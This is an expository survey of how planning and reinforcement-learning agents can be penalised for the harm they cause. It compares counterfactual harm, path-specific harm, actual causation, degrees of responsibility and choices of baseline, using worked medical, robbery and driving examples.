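# Penalising Agents for the Harm They Cause: Counterfactual-Harm and Causal-Responsibility Terms in Planning and Reinforcement Learning

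## Why an agent might be penalised for what it causes

A harm penalty is a term in an artificial agent's objective that lowers the agent's score when its action leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. The penalty does not apply to a misfortune that would have happened anyway. The idea draws on both the theory of sequential decisions, in which an agent picks actions to collect reward, and the theory of causation, which gives "otherwise" a definite meaning.

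Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, motivate penalising agents for the harm they cause with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of that 40% recover on their own, so the survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction, so its survival rate is also 0.8.

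Anyone who counts only survivors has no reason to choose between the two treatments. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died without it too. Some of the people who die after treatment 2 would have recovered without treatment.

This description of doctors is a little too simple. Psychologists do find that people mind harm from acting more than harm from failing to act, a tendency they call omission bias. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes it as robust in medical decisions. Some people, for example, refuse a vaccine of minimal risk against a common and dangerous illness. But the physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh interviewed for *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* weighted regret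 about leaving a sick patient untreated three times as heavily as regret about treating someone wrongly. Medical ethics doesn't settle the matter either. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that a physician meets the accepted standard of care by giving a treatment that does as well on average as the alternative, even if some patients would have fared better on the alternative. In the two-treatment case, though, survival is equal, so a doctor who prefers not to cause deaths can act on that preference without lowering the survival rate.

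A conventional objective does not capture this difference. It scores only the agent's action and the observed outcome, and death is the same outcome under either treatment. The designer could penalise deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1, and in this example that would work. But Richens and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such repairs cannot work in general. For every objective that depends only on actions and observed outcomes, there is some change in how outcomes come about after which a top-scoring policy does needless harm, even if the agent retrains in the changed environment. The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that one is likely. Still, it explains why they want the objective itself to include the comparison with what would have happened, which the agent can recompute, instead of relying on penalties fixed in advance.

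Both treatments have an 80% chance of survival and a 20% chance of death, so a penalty on risk would not distinguish them: any measure of spread or of worst cases is the same for both. A penalty on every bad outcome also fails, because it penalises both treatments equally for their 20% death rate.

### Rewards, planning and learning

The usual formal setting for such an agent is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing the action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.99, as Murphy calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one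 that needs 17. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on. For the best policy, the values satisfy Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V(s′) ]

In words, a state is worth the reward for the best action available in it plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and rewards, the agent can solve this equation by computation alone, which is called planning. More often they are unknown, and the agent has to learn a good policy from experience, which is called reinforcement learning. Many systems combine the two by learning a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then planning with it.

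Maximising value in this sense can harm individuals. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example in which four patients each face two decisions in a row between surgery and medication. The harm rate is the probability that the chosen action gives a person a worse outcome than the comparison action, here medication, would have given them. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, with an average harm rate of one half. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and a harm rate of one quarter. An agent that maximises reward chooses surgery both times. Its objective cannot capture the trade-off between the extra point and the added harm, because the reward for surgery contains no record of how each patient would have done on medication.

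### Holding the luck fixed

Transition probabilities do not contain that record either. They give the chance that a patient dies under treatment 2 and the chance that a patient dies untreated, but they do not show whether the patients who die under treatment 2 would also have died untreated.

The remedy is to write a random transition as a fixed function with an extra random input, s′ = M(s, a, ε), where ε stands for everything the state leaves out. Murphy notes that this is standard practice in control theory and in research on causality. A structural causal model treats every observed variable this way. It consists of observed variables, unobserved noise variables with a probability distribution over them, and one function for each observed variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and its noise. Once the noise values are set, they determine every observed variable.

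Richens and colleagues build such a model for the two treatments. Its noise consists of three hidden traits that occur independently. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they recover if left alone, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2.

| Treatment | The patient recovers if | Share who recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | robust | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | robust, or not resistant | 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
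| Treatment 2 | not allergic | 0.8 |

Suppose a patient received treatment 2 and died, and we want to know the probability that she would have lived without it. The calculation has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the noise, here her traits, from what happened. She died on treatment 2, so she was allergic. Her death gives no information about whether she was robust, so that probability stays at 0.5. Action changes the treatment to "none" and keeps her traits the same. Prediction then runs the model again. Untreated, she recovers if she is robust, so she would have lived with probability 0.5.

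The same steps give a different answer for a patient who died after treatment 1. He must have been resistant and not robust, since any other combination would have saved him. He would therefore also have died without the treatment.

These steps define what a counterfactual is, and Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, warn against reading them as a way of measuring some fact that exists apart from the model. The answer depends heavily on how the noise enters the equations, so two models that match on every survival rate can give different answers for this patient.

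### Observing, intervening and looking back

Researchers on causality, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguish three kinds of question, of which counterfactual questions are the hardest. An example in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) shows how much the answers to the three kinds can differ. Physicians at a clinic give drug A to the oldest fifth of their patients and drug B to everyone else. Young patients recover more easily on either drug, so suppose A cures the youngest 40% of people and B only the youngest 20%.

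An observer of the clinic sees that a quarter of the patients on B recover and nobody on A does, because everyone on A is old, so B looks better. Someone who intervenes and gives each drug to everybody in turn finds that A cures 40% and B cures 20%. The counterfactual question is whether A would have cured a particular patient who took B and did not recover. He is not in the oldest fifth, because he took B, or in the youngest fifth, because B failed. A cures only the youngest 40%, so it would have cured him only if he is in the second-youngest fifth. That is one of the three fifths he could be in, so the chance is one in three.

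The three steps of the calculation cover all of these questions, though only counterfactual queries need both the abduction and action steps. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that omitting the action step leaves an observational query, and omitting abduction leaves an interventional one.

The difference between interventional and counterfactual questions matters when computing the penalty with an ordinary simulator. A planner that returns to an earlier state, tries another action and draws new random numbers answers the interventional question of what would happen to patients like this one. It has to reuse the original random numbers to answer the counterfactual question of what would have happened to this patient. In a driving example, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) defines the target as the outcome of a different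 manoeuvre in the same realised world, where the other road users move as they did.

Learning from experience does not remove the need for a causal model. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent which learns from its own actions can estimate their effects directly from the frequencies it records, since no hidden factor influences both its choices and its rewards. They make an exception for questions in hindsight, such as "I failed to score; what if I had taken a shot instead of passing?", which need a causal model however the agent gathered its data. Penalising harm requires answering a question of this kind, at least when the penalty depends on how the individual case turned out.

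### The harm of each treatment

The default action, the baseline for judging the agent's choice, is "no treatment" here. A treatment then harms the patients who die after it but would have recovered without it (the formal definition also covers outcomes that are better or worse by degrees). Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 because robust patients still recover on it. Treatment 2 harms the patients who are both robust and allergic, so its harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, meaning that one patient in ten dies of the drug but would have lived without it.

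In the same model, treatment 1 rescues patients who are neither robust nor resistant, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the total. Treatment 2 rescues those who are neither robust nor allergic, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for each treatment, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Treatment 2 saves more people but also kills some, and an objective based on survival combines these effects into one net figure. A penalty counts the harm separately. Subtracting the harm, weighted by the agent's harm aversion λ, from the survival rate leaves treatment 1 with a score of 0.8 and treatment 2 with 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

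The figure of 0.1 assumes that whether the drug kills a patient is independent of whether that patient would have recovered untreated. The survival rates alone are consistent with any figure from 0 to 0.2. The zero for treatment 1 also depends on the stipulation that the drug has no effect on the people it fails to cure.

Besides breaking ties, a positive λ will sometimes make the agent choose an action with a lower chance of survival to avoid causing deaths. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) gives an example in which this looks absurd. A player must fire one of two guns at himself. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7, independently. If the first gun is the default, switching to the second saves him in 6 cases out of 42 and kills him in 5. If a death caused counts twice as much as a death averted, he should stay with the first gun, even though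 it is more dangerous.

Gelman and Mikhaeil do not conclude that the weighting is always wrong. They also apply the same numbers to two snakebite antidotes that each fail in people with a particular genetic condition. Switching antidotes would then kill a definite group of people, and reluctance to sacrifice them is at least understandable. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, use the numbers in a courtroom example. Cash bail would prevent rearrest for about 14% of defendants and cause it for about 12%, and a judge might reasonably decline to impose it. They also prove that such preferences are consistent, provided one ranks whole sets of possible outcomes, including those that did not occur.

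The disagreement depends on what the noise represents. In the antidote case it represents a lasting trait of the patient, so there is a fact about who would have lived, whereas in roulette it represents the spin of a cylinder, and there is no particular person who would have avoided the bullet with the other gun. The allergy and robustness in the two-treatment example are traits, so that example is like the antidote case. A designer whose noise is harder to classify will have to decide which kind it is, since the mathematics of the structural causal model is the same either way.

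The designer of a penalised agent has several choices to make. They must define harm, or responsibility for it, and choose which action or policy to compare the agent's behaviour with. They must also decide whether to judge an action by what the agent could expect or by what actually happened. The penalty needs a weight and a form that a planner or learning algorithm can use. Finally, the designer needs a way to estimate outcomes that never happened and a test of whether the penalty improves the agent's behaviour.

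## Defining the harm or responsibility to be penalised

The penalty on treatment 2 came from comparing each patient's outcome with what would have happened on the default action. This follows the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Philosophers discuss this account more than any other, but they haven't settled on it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who thinks harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved notions. A penalty has to be a number, so a designer must still pick a formula. Some formulas compare outcomes, while others first require that the agent's action caused the bad outcome.

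### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues turn the comparative account into a formula. Let a be the action the agent took, ā the default action, x whatever the action could not affect (a patient's medical history, say), y the outcome that followed, and U the utility of the person affected, which need not be the agent's own objective. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

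Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced in the same case, and y* ranges over its possible values. The probability is computed by abduction, action and prediction. The maximum clips each difference at zero, so possibilities in which the default would have been worse neither add to the harm nor reduce it. The benefit, b, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the formula gives a harm of 0.5 for the woman who died on treatment 2, which is her chance of recovering untreated. Before treating anyone, a doctor averages over the possible outcomes. A fifth of patients will die, with a harm of 0.5 each, and the rest will not be harmed, so the expected harm is 0.1.

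Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the expected utility gained over the default. The proof starts with Δ = U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y*), the gain for one pair of actual and counterfactual outcomes.

1. Whatever the sign of Δ, max{0, Δ} − max{0, −Δ} = Δ.
2. Averaged over all pairings of y and y*, the left side is E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x].
3. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the right side becomes E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x].

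The last step assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

Suppose a second action brings K more units of both expected benefit and expected harm than the first. By the identity, the two actions have equal expected utility, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, however large K is. If the agent instead maximises utility minus λ times harm, its objective becomes a constant plus b − (1 + λ)h, and it accepts an extra unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit.

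The identity also shows why the survival rates are consistent with any harm between 0 and 0.2 for treatment 2. The rates determine only the difference between benefit and harm, so raising both by the same amount leaves the rates unchanged.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a version of this definition to software that gives a human expert a set of likely answers. The default is the expert's unaided prediction, so the software can do harm only when the expert would have been right alone. The method searches for software settings that keep average harm below a bound the user chooses, instead of weighing harm against accuracy.

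### When someone else would have done it anyway

Comparing whole outcomes goes wrong when a second culprit is waiting. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs. Had she not done so, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Let A = 1 if Alice robs Bob, E = 1 if Eve does, and B = 1 if Bob still has his clubs, and let B also be Bob's utility. The equations are

E = 1 − A
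B = 1 if A = 0 and E = 0; otherwise B = 0

Alice robs Bob, so A = 1, E = 0 and B = 0. Under the default action, not robbing, A = 0, so Eve robs him instead, E = 1, and B is still 0. Bob's utility is the same either way, so Alice's counterfactual harm is zero, yet few people would accept that she did him no harm. Under such a penalty, an agent could take anything that somebody else was about to take and not be penalised.

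To deal with this, Richens and colleagues define a path-specific version of harm. The designer picks a set g of arrows in the causal graph. In the imagined world the default action has its effect only through those arrows, and through every other arrow a variable goes on receiving the value it had in fact. If M_g is the model altered in this way, then

h_g(a, x, y) = Σ over y* of P(Y_ā = y* in M_g | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

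For the robbery, the designer blocks the arrow from A to E, so Eve still does nothing, as she actually did. With A = 0 and E = 0, Bob keeps his clubs, and Alice's harm is 1 − 0 = 1. This is her direct harm, while the unrestricted formula gives her total harm.

Penalising direct harm in every case doesn't work either. Richens and colleagues show why with two examples in which Alice prevents something worse. In the first, Bob has $2 and is being followed by two thieves, Alice and Eve. Alice steals $1, which puts Bob on his guard and stops Eve from stealing both dollars. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice can't reach them, but she has a clear shot at Bob and kills him painlessly.

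The two stories have the same equations. If Alice does nothing, Eve acts and Bob gets the worst outcome, worth 0. If Alice acts, Eve cannot, and Bob gets the middle outcome, worth 1. If neither acted, Bob would get the best outcome, worth 2. In both stories, Alice's total harm is max{0, 0 − 1} = 0, and her direct harm, with Eve's inaction held fixed, is 2 − 1 = 1. Yet intuitively, the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not.

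A formula that takes only the equations, the utilities and the default action must return the same number for both stories. Richens and colleagues conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous, and that the two cases need different harm questions. They ask about direct harm in the thief's case and total harm in the shooter's, because the shooter fired to stop what Eve was going to do.

That reason is sensible, but it comes from outside the model, which has no variable for why Alice fired. The thief also acted when she did because of Eve. Someone has to decide which causal arrows count in each kind of situation an artificial agent may meet.

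### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The other approach starts from causation. Lawyers use the but-for test: an act caused an outcome if, but for the act, the outcome would not have occurred. Alice's robbery fails this test for the same reason that her total harm is zero. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by running it under a contingency, which is a supposition about the other variables in the model. There are three versions of their definition, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the latest. In a model M with noise values u, X = x is an actual cause of an event φ if three conditions hold:

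AC1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. Both the cause and the event really happened.

AC2 requires that, for some set of variables W with actual values w and some alternative value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. That is, setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents φ.

AC3. X is minimal. No smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The sign ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that model, an arrow means that a variable is forced to a value, and ¬ means "not". X can be several events at once, so AC3 excludes combinations that contain unnecessary events. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

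In the robbery example, φ is the outcome that Bob has no clubs. If we hold Eve's action fixed at E = 0 and set A = 0, Bob has his clubs, so Alice's robbery is an actual cause of φ. The calculation is the same as for direct harm, except that AC2 accepts any set W that gives this result, so nobody has to choose the path.

Some outcomes have two causes that operate together, each sufficient by itself. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match in it, and either would have burned it down. Neither passes the but-for test, and freezing the lightning at its actual value doesn't help, because the forest then burns without the match. On Halpern's 2015 version, the cause is therefore the pair, and the match is only part of it. The original version is more liberal because it allows other variables to be changed as well as frozen. Without the lightning, the fire depends on the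 match alone, so the match can count as a cause by itself. The original version also requires that the fire still happen when the match is dropped and there is no lightning, which it does. Halpern proved that any part of a cause on the 2015 version is a cause on both older versions.

He also says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, only that it is useful. Researchers still disagree. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) disputes that any existing definition should be the definition of actual causation, and notes that some authors would rather keep several.

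Being a cause is all or nothing, while a penalty usually needs degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, supply them using the original version:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables one must change before the outcome hinges on X. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If he wins 6–5, every vote for him is already decisive and each has a degree of 1.

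These degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole. They also don't include utility, so a designer who wants a penalty must multiply them by some measure of how bad the outcome was. The measure describes people's judgements of responsibility fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey, reports an experiment in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The Chockler–Halpern model predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the truth.

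The count k depends on the choice of variables. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change (Billy doesn't throw) makes her throw decisive, and they give Billy 0. But their better model has a variable for whether Billy's rock hits. Freezing that variable at its actual value, "no", makes Suzy's throw decisive with no changes, so the formula gives her 1. To keep the 1/2, the modeller has to rule out as unreasonable a world in which Billy, who never misses, throws at a standing bottle and misses.

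Agents that act repeatedly raise a worse problem. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study settings in which several agents act in turn on incomplete information. They describe an assassin who poisons a victim's water at the first of two opportunities. If he would have tried only once, his degree of responsibility is 1. If his policy was to poison the water at the second opportunity whenever it was still clean, his degree falls to 1/2, because undoing the harm requires changing his first action and also supposing that he would not take the second. A penalty proportional to this degree would therefore be half as large for the more determined assassin.

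They fix this by leaving the agent's own actions in the contingency out of the count, which gives the assassin a degree of 1 under either policy. They also average over all the actual causes in which an agent takes part, with weights the designer chooses, instead of using only the cause that gives the highest degree.

### Causation together with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues define harm by combining actual causation with utility. The modeller fixes a default utility d, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An action x that led to outcome o harms a person if

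H1. u(o) < d, and

H2. There is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′, with u(o′) > u(o), such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

"Rather than" means that x′ would have led to o′ with some variables frozen at their actual values (the contingency test). They call the harm strict if o is also no better than what x′ would have led to with nothing frozen (their condition H3).

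Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this into an amount:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

They take the largest value over all the alternatives x′ and outcomes o′ that meet the causal condition. The minimum keeps the standard from exceeding what was possible. Suppose a diner owes a customary tip of $20 on a $100 bill but has only $5. If utility is the tip divided by 100, then d = 0.2. Giving all $5 does the waiter no harm, since she could not have given more. Giving $1 causes a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

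Alice's robbery causes a harm of 1 when d is set at the value of Bob's having his clubs. To illustrate preventing worse, Beckers and colleagues use a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle in its lane. It will hit the vehicle in 8 seconds, and the driver, also named Bob, would need 10 to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. This outcome is worth 0.5, whereas hitting the vehicle would have been worth 0 and escaping unhurt 1. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the vehicle and suppose that it had not hit the fence either, Bob would have been unhurt. With d = 1, the car therefore harmed him by 0.5. It did not strictly harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

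Bob may reply that the car should have alerted him, and that he would have swerved around the obstacle in time. In a model that includes alerting as a third option and assumes he is right about swerving, he is strictly harmed. The definition doesn't settle whether Bob or the manufacturer is right, but it shows that they disagree about which actions to count as available.

If the default is set to the best outcome, the thief who took $1 and the shooter who spared Bob torture each did a harm of 1, though neither harm is strict. A modeller can distinguish the two cases by lowering the shooter's default to the utility of a painless death, so that H1 fails and the shooter did no harm. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating disputes over euthanasia in the same way, as disagreements about the default. So in their account too, finding that the shooter did no harm depends on a judgement from outside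 the equations, but about a utility level instead of a path.

### The dispute between the two camps

The two definitions assign different amounts of harm to the treatments that motivated the penalty. With no treatment as the default, counterfactual harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues, who compare each treatment with every alternative and take being cured as the default utility, get 0.16 and 0.2. On their definition, treatment 1 harms the patients who die on it but would have lived on treatment 2, a proportion of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Treatment 2 harms everyone who dies on it (0.2), because the drug kills them before the disease can.

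Both analyses favour treatment 1, but for different reasons. Of the patients who die on treatment 2, 80% would have lived on treatment 1, so comparing whole outcomes gives a harm of 0.16 for treatment 2 as well. The remaining 0.04 comes from allergic patients who were neither robust nor responsive to treatment 1, and who would have died whatever the doctor did. On this analysis, these deaths account for the whole gap between the treatments.

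Richens and colleagues object that medicine does not use the word "harm" this way. A drug that works less well than another for some patients is less beneficial to them, and people call it harmful only if it does worse than no treatment. Beckers and colleagues answer that with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so not treating would be preferable to treatment 2. That is true if the doctor only minimises harm, but not always if the doctor maximises survival minus λ times harm. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 scores higher for any λ below 3. The objection holds for λ above 3.

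Richens and colleagues also criticise the causal definition using cases where holding someone else's reaction fixed gives an odd result. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold the first sharpshooter fixed at not firing and suppose the officer attempts a rescue, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. The officer's inaction is therefore an actual cause of the death, and any default utility that makes the shooting a harm also makes the inaction a harm. The strict version doesn't help, because the soldier would have been no better off if the officer had attempted a rescue.

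Triantafyllou and colleagues give a similar example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. If the poison is held fixed in the wine and the bodyguard puts the antidote there instead, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But he could not have saved the victim, because the assassin would always have poisoned the other drink.

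Such cases were common in simulations of Goofspiel, a card game used as a benchmark for learning agents, with 12 actions per game. In most games, Halpern's 2015 definition counted at least two actions as parts of causes even though the player would have had different information in the imagined world. The but-for test did so with at least three. Correcting for this, and for superfluous contingencies like the one that implicates the bodyguard, changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the attribution method.

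The table compares the measures. The default actions are not robbing, not stealing, not shooting, attempting the rescue and putting the antidote in the wine. Unless otherwise noted, the default utility is the utility of the best outcome.

| Case | Total counterfactual harm | Harm with everyone else's actions held fixed | Beckers–Chockler–Halpern harm | Intuitive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob just before Eve would | 0 | 1 | 1 | Harm |
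| Alice steals $1 and forestalls a theft of $2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Harm |
| Alice shoots Bob to spare him torture | 0 | 1 | 1, or 0 with a lower default | No harm |
| The officer attempts no rescue | 0 | 0 | 1 | No harm |
| The bodyguard protects the wrong drink | 0 | 1 | 1 | No harm |

No measure matches intuition throughout. Counting successes would be pointless, since each camp picked its cases to embarrass the other.

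Another objection to the default utility is that it belongs to the victim, so it applies equally to everyone who affects him. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve then robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Richens and colleagues point out that a default utility high enough to make Eve's robbery a harm also makes Alice's decision a harm. A default action avoids this, because Alice's default can be to keep her clubs, which she had no obligation to give away.

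In the second case, Bob has $1, Alice steals $K from him through his credit card, and Eve reimburses him out of pity. Bob ends with $1, which is what he could have expected, so H1 fails and, under the definition, the theft did no harm. For the definition to give a harm of K, the default would have to be 1 + K or more, but then what Bob could expect would depend on how much Alice stole.

Beckers and colleagues raise two strong objections of their own. The first is that a default action can never count as harmful, because it is compared with itself. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them and sets off a rare, terrible allergic reaction does no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and that someone asking about the drug's own effects should compare it with no treatment. This answers the objection, but it leaves a lot to the judgement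 of whoever picks the baseline. The second objection is that a modeller who may choose which paths count can tailor the result, so Beckers and colleagues ask for a principled way of choosing. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers who estimate path-specific effects have always had to specify the path. That is true, but those researchers are deciding what to measure, while a company that picks the path for its own product's penalty is deciding what the product may do without being penalised.

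### What each definition costs to compute

Expected counterfactual harm takes little computation to estimate once the designer has a structural causal model. For each draw of the noise, the designer runs the model once with the action and once with the default, then averages the clipped differences across draws. The path-specific version needs the same two runs with some variables held fixed. Both versions work with continuous quantities such as drug doses.

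The causal definition requires a search over alternative actions and over sets of variables to freeze, and the number of such sets doubles with each added variable. Beckers and colleagues proved that deciding whether an action did harm is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Computing the amount of harm is also intractable, and they expect both tasks to take time exponential in the number of variables. They don't think this matters much in practice, because most questions about harm involve a handful of variables with a few values each. The but-for test, which freezes no variables, takes time proportional to the number of alternative actions. Richens and colleagues doubt that real cases are so small, since even their simple model of drug dosing has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which cannot be enumerated.

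Better algorithms narrow the gap somewhat. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses an automated solver to search for causes of failure, under a probabilistic definition related to Halpern and Pearl's. The method tries a coarse version of the model first and refines it only if it finds no cause, which improved efficiency by up to 95%. It worked on two standard control problems (a car climbing out of a valley and a lunar lander) and on a simulated F-16 autopilot. But each search looks for the cause of a given failure in a given model, and a learning agent would have to repeat something similar for every action it considers.

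### Adding up harm

All these formulas measure harm to one person, so a designer has to combine the results across people. The usual way is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the products. Beckers and colleagues argue that this is not always appropriate, and propose first applying a weighting function w to each probability, making the total the sum of w(probability) × harm.

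Their example is a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit, with one fatal accident per million trips, or at 80% of the limit, with half as many. Expected harm is lower for the slower car if a death counts as a large enough loss, but most people want the faster one. A weighting function that rounds one in two million down to zero reproduces their preference. This is plausible as psychology, but it seems a poor idea for a safety penalty because it would make the car ignore the rare deaths that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

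Their proposal for groups is easier to adopt. The designer lists in advance the groups that a policy must not single out. The policy receives a fixed extra penalty α if the average harm in any of these groups exceeds the population average by more than β. Two policies that each harm 1,000 people in 100,000 then score differently if one harms only members of a single poor minority.

### Which quantity for which task

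Counterfactual harm is the natural penalty for a planner or learner that acts on one person at a time and has a default that the people concerned accept. It is a simple average, it works with continuous actions, and the designer can use the identity to see what effect each unit of λ has.

When other people react to the agent, the designer has to decide whether to credit the agent for the wrongs it prevents. The car that steers into the fence should surely get that credit, so its penalty should use total harm. An agent that handles other people's money probably should not, because nobody wants it to learn the excuse that "someone else would have taken it". Penalising direct harm removes that excuse, provided the designer chooses which causal arrows to block before seeing the results.

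The Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition suits an accident investigation better than a training loop. An investigator has one event and a few variables, can complete the search, and wants to consider options that the system's designers left out, such as alerting the driver.

The degree of responsibility is useful when many agents together cause an outcome that none of them could have prevented alone. After an 11–0 vote for a harmful measure, every voter's counterfactual harm is zero, so a penalty based on it would penalise nobody. A penalty based on the degree of responsibility would assign each voter a sixth of the loss. If the agents act more than once, the degree of responsibility needs the correction that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose. It also doesn't depend on what an agent knew when it acted, which Chockler and Halpern treat separately as blame.

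## Choosing the action or policy to compare with

Counterfactual harm can only be calculated relative to a default action. In the two-treatment example, the default so far has been no treatment, but a hospital could equally compare each choice with treatment 1 or treatment 2. For the same robust, resistant and allergic patients, the expected harm under each default is as follows.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
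|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

The 0.3, for instance, is the share of patients whom treatment 1 rescues. An agent that maximises the survival rate minus λ times the harm chooses treatment 1 under the first two defaults and treatment 2 under the third.

One way to avoid choosing a default is to assign each action its largest harm over all possible defaults. Richens and colleagues mention this option and find it undesirable in every example they examine. Here it gives both treatments a harm of 0.16, so the difference that motivated the penalty disappears.

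### What each baseline permits and penalises

If the default is to do nothing, the agent is penalised only when it leaves someone worse off than if it had done nothing, so it can withhold any help without penalty. Beckers and colleagues give an example in which this seems right. A hospital could save five patients by taking the organs of Billy, a healthy passer-by. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. But under the same default, a hospital that let the five die while it had donated organs in the refrigerator would also have harmed nobody.

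Li and colleagues use a related baseline. They rank the possible actions in advance by severity or cost and compare a harsher action with a milder one, as when a school chooses between expulsion, detention and tutoring. The agent can always avoid the penalty by choosing the mildest action.

Doing nothing is hard to define for a machine already in motion. For the self-driving car heading towards a stationary vehicle, doing nothing meant a collision. An engineer can instead write a safe policy by hand as the comparison, such as the braking policy that Vaskov and colleagues use in driving simulations. The agent then incurs a penalty only when the outcome is worse than braking would have produced, as in a crash that braking would have avoided. It incurs no penalty for braking, even if the car behind runs into it.

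Comparing with a standard of care, such as a clinical guideline, penalises neglect. If the guideline is treatment 1, leaving patients untreated has a harm of 0.3. But the comparison also discourages the agent from departing from the guideline, even for something better. Suppose a new drug saves 85% of patients, independently of whether treatment 1 would have saved them. Switching raises the survival rate by 0.05, but 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 of all patients would die on the new drug and would have lived on treatment 1, so an agent with λ above about 0.42 stays with the guideline.

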